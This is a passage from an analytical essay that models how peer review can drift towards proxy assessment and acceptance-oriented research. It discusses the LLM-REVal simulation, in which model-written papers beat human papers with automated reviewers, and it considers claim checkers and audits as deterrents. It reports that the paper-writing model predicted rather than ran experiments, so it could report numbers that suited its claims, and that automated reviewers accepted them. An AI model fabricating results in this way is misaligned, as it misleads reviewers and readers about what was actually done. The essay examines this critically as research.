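| Acceptance-oriented | 0.1 | 45% | 0.35 | 65% | 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.2 | 65% | 0.45 | 45% | 0.25 |

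Acceptance-oriented work has a payoff 0.1 lower than exploratory work if every reviewer is careful, and 0.3 higher if every reviewer uses proxies. When a share y of reviews rely on proxies, the difference is −0.1 + 0.4y, so acceptance-oriented work has the higher payoff once y exceeds 25%.

Proxy assessment saves a reviewer time, especially when the workload is heavy. Careful assessment benefits reviewers privately because they value being accurate. Liu and colleagues assume that acceptance-oriented authors add to the workload, so proxy assessment becomes more attractive as the share of such authors, x, grows. In their example, the advantage of proxy assessment is −0.2 + 0.4x, which is positive when x exceeds 50%.

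Strategies spread because people copy whatever pays better:

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (−0.1 + 0.4y)

rate of change of y = v × y × (1 − y) × (−0.2 + 0.4x)

The number v measures how fast reviewers adjust compared with authors. The factors x × (1 − x) and y × (1 − y) make change slow when nearly everyone follows the same strategy.

Suppose 40% of authors are acceptance-oriented and 40% of reviews use proxies. Acceptance-oriented work then has an advantage of 0.06, so the share of acceptance-oriented authors, x, rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.06, or 0.0144. Proxy assessment has a disadvantage of 0.04, so if v is 1, the share of proxy reviews, y, falls at a rate of 0.0096. If x passes 50% before y falls below 25%, reviewers start turning to proxies too, and both shares climb towards 100%. If y falls below 25% first, both shares shrink towards zero.

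Solving Liu and colleagues' boundary equation shows that this community ends up with proxy review at v = 1 and with careful review only if v is above about 2.4. Faster reviewers don't always help, because they adopt proxies sooner once most authors are acceptance-oriented. In a simulation from 1,681 starting points, the number that ended in careful review rose from 462 at v = 0.25 to 642 at v = 4. Retraining a writing model every few days, while reviewers change their habits once a conference season, would resemble the low-v case.

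Both end states accept 65% of submissions, so publication counts would look the same. Liu and colleagues report that proxy review lowers the scientific value of accepted papers by 40%, which follows directly from their assumption that an accepted exploratory paper has a value of 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has a value of 0.6. When they set the second value to 1.2 instead, authors and reviewers behave exactly as before, but proxy review produces more scientific value than careful review.

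### What holds for other parameter values

The two stable outcomes don't depend on these exact numbers. Liu and colleagues prove that both exist whenever two conditions hold. Acceptance-oriented work must do worse than exploratory work under fully careful review but better under full proxy review, and careful review must be worthwhile when all authors are exploratory but not when all are acceptance-oriented. Other values that meet these conditions only move the boundary between the outcomes. In the simulations below, changing the structure of the model can remove one or both outcomes.

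| Change to the model | Start with 10% acceptance-oriented, 10% proxy | Start with 80% acceptance-oriented, 80% proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Careful review, exploratory work | Proxy review, acceptance-oriented work |
| Workload affects reviewers along a curve | Same as above | Same as above |
| Some people switch strategy at random | Mostly careful and exploratory | Mostly proxy and acceptance-oriented |
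| Acceptance-oriented authors write twice as many papers | Proxy review, acceptance-oriented work | Proxy review, acceptance-oriented work |
| Fixed number of acceptances | Careful review, 25% acceptance-oriented | Proxy review, acceptance-oriented work |
| Authors' choices don't affect reviewers | Careful review, exploratory work | Careful review, exploratory work |
| Proxy reviewers favour exploratory work | Careful review, exploratory work | Careful review, exploratory work |
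| Careful checking is worth more when acceptance-oriented work is common | Endless cycles | Endless cycles |

Doubling output has the most worrying effect. Two acceptance-oriented papers yield 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 under careful review, compared with 0.45 for one exploratory paper, so careful review no longer deters authors from writing acceptance-oriented papers. A limit on submissions, like arXiv's, would directly reduce this advantage. The row in which authors don't affect reviewers is less reassuring than it looks, because that version of the model also assumes that reviewers prefer careful assessment at any workload.

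Liu and colleagues suggest testing the model by varying reviewers' workloads independently of the papers and measuring how much the reviewers check. If heavier workloads did not reduce checking, the feedback from authors to reviewers would be missing. They also discuss the ICML 2026 experiment on reviewers' use of language models, in which the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions. This is weak evidence against the feedback, since the experiment varied permission to use language models rather than workload.

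### Papers by language models against papers by people

The closest thing to a measurement of how authors adapt to automated reviewers is a simulation. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written ICLR submissions on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write a competing paper from each submission's keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then played three reviewers and an area chair, and papers needed an average score of at least 6 out of 10 to be accepted.

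The language model's paper scored higher in 66% of the pairs, the human paper in 26%, and the rest tied. The simulation accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human ones. This 29-point gap is wider than the 20 points that Liu and colleagues assumed for proxy review, but their gap was between acceptance-oriented and exploratory research, not between model and human authors.

To save time, Li and colleagues had the model that wrote the papers predict results instead of running experiments, so it could report whatever numbers suited its claims. A checker that compares a paper's claims with its results might find nothing wrong. The simulation is therefore better evidence that automated reviewers accept invented results than that they miss overclaims.

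To find out whether the winning papers were better, Li and colleagues selected the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in the model's favour. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science, three of whom co-wrote the study, judged the pairs without knowing who had written which paper, with two people judging each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the model's in 10 (33.3%), with three ties.

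A split of 17 to 10 could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.25), so it doesn't establish that people prefer the human papers. It is better evidence that the automated reviewer was overconfident, since it had favoured the model's paper in all 15 pairs. If its scores tracked quality, the model's papers should have been most clearly better in these pairs. Li and colleagues had also removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to hide their origin, which probably made those papers less convincing. Still, the check provides little evidence about the other 85 pairs, and only seven of the thirteen judges had ever reviewed a paper.

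The simulation then allowed rejected papers to be revised in response to the automated reviews and resubmitted. Every model-written paper was accepted within two rounds of revision, but 5% of the human-written papers were still rejected after five. After the first revision, average scores rose by 0.30 for the model-written papers and 0.36 for the human-written ones. Some of this rise may be due to chance, because only papers with low scores were revised, and unedited copies were not rescored for comparison, a check that Hatzel and colleagues did include.

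Using DeepSeek as both author and reviewer could also explain part of the preference. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also gave the model's papers higher average scores, though only on three topics. All these reviewers date from 2025 or earlier. There is evidence against a bias in real reviews. Liu and colleagues report that Sharma, Joachims and Dean analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs and found that differences in quality explained why model-assisted reviews seemed to favour model-assisted papers. If a larger blind panel preferred the model's papers in the original pairs, that would be direct evidence against the bias that Li and colleagues infer.

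The incentive to polish a paper also depends on whether automated reviewers reward presentation. In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) models reviewers who use AI to avoid reading a paper, and assumes that their reports are pure noise. In this model, polishing influences only the reviewers who read the paper, so its benefit falls as more reviewers stop reading and rises again when AI-written reports are detected. Liu and colleagues get the opposite result because they assume that their proxy reviewers respond to presentation. The evidence favours this assumption, since scores in LLM-REVal rose when a model polished the wording of human-written papers.

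### How cheap checking could deter overclaiming

The equations that predict collapse in the model by You and colleagues can also predict recovery, because proxy effort brings no benefit once reviewers can verify every claim. The AAAI trial showed that automated checking is already cheap enough to cover every submission. But q, the model's verification rate, should count only checks that determine whether a claim is supported. A checker that reads every paper and catches 35% of the overclaims provides a q of at most 0.35 for those claims, and close to zero for any kind of overclaim it always misses.

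In the model by Liu and colleagues, reviewers use proxies to save time. A good claim checker would reduce that saving by finding the relevant table or the missing comparison. With the numbers above, cutting the saving by more than half would make careful review the better choice at any workload. Reviewers would stop using proxies, and exploratory work would then give authors a higher payoff. Paying careful reviewers more than 0.2 has the same effect. The payment can be temporary. Starting from 80% acceptance-oriented authors and 80% proxy reviews, a payment of 0.3 for 43 units of the model's time is enough, although those units don't correspond to months or years.

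Random audits are another option. You et al. argue that even a low audit rate would discourage claims that cannot survive scrutiny, but they don't include audits in their equations. Liu et al. include them and find that an audit guarantees recovery only if it covers more than 75% of papers. The threshold is so high because authors who fail an audit lose only that acceptance.

Adding a penalty changes the result. Suppose that all reviewers use proxies, the conference audits 10% of papers, acceptance-oriented papers overclaim and exploratory ones don't. Acceptance-oriented work still has an advantage of −0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.26. If the audit catches 90% of overclaiming papers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the penalty, P, has to satisfy:

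0.1 × (0.90 − 0.05) × P > 0.26

A penalty of about 3.1 times the value of an acceptance is enough to deter overclaiming, and sound authors lose only about 0.015 of that value on average. If the audit instead catches 55% of overclaims and wrongly flags 35% of sound papers, the penalty has to exceed 13 times the value of an acceptance. Sound authors would then lose about 0.46 on average, more than the 0.27 they could expect to gain by submitting. An accurate audit of a few papers can therefore deter overclaiming where an inaccurate one would drive away honest authors. False alarms limit the penalty for a single overclaim in training for the same reason. An audit could plausibly be this accurate when a number contradicts a table. It is much less likely to be for "makes models harmful", since experts disagree about how many models would be enough to support that claim.

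Authors can use cheap checkers too. If a checker catches an overclaim 90% of the time and its misses are random, an author who tries ten rewordings has a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Running the check again would remove most of this advantage, but would not help against a wording that the checker consistently misses.

You et al. cite one experiment that illustrates both possibilities. At NeurIPS 2024, a language-model assistant checked authors' answers to the conference's checklist of good research practices. Compliance improved, but authors could satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications. To test deterrence directly, researchers could tell a random half of authors, before they write, that a claim checker will read their papers. Experts who don't know which authors were told would then count the overclaims in both groups.
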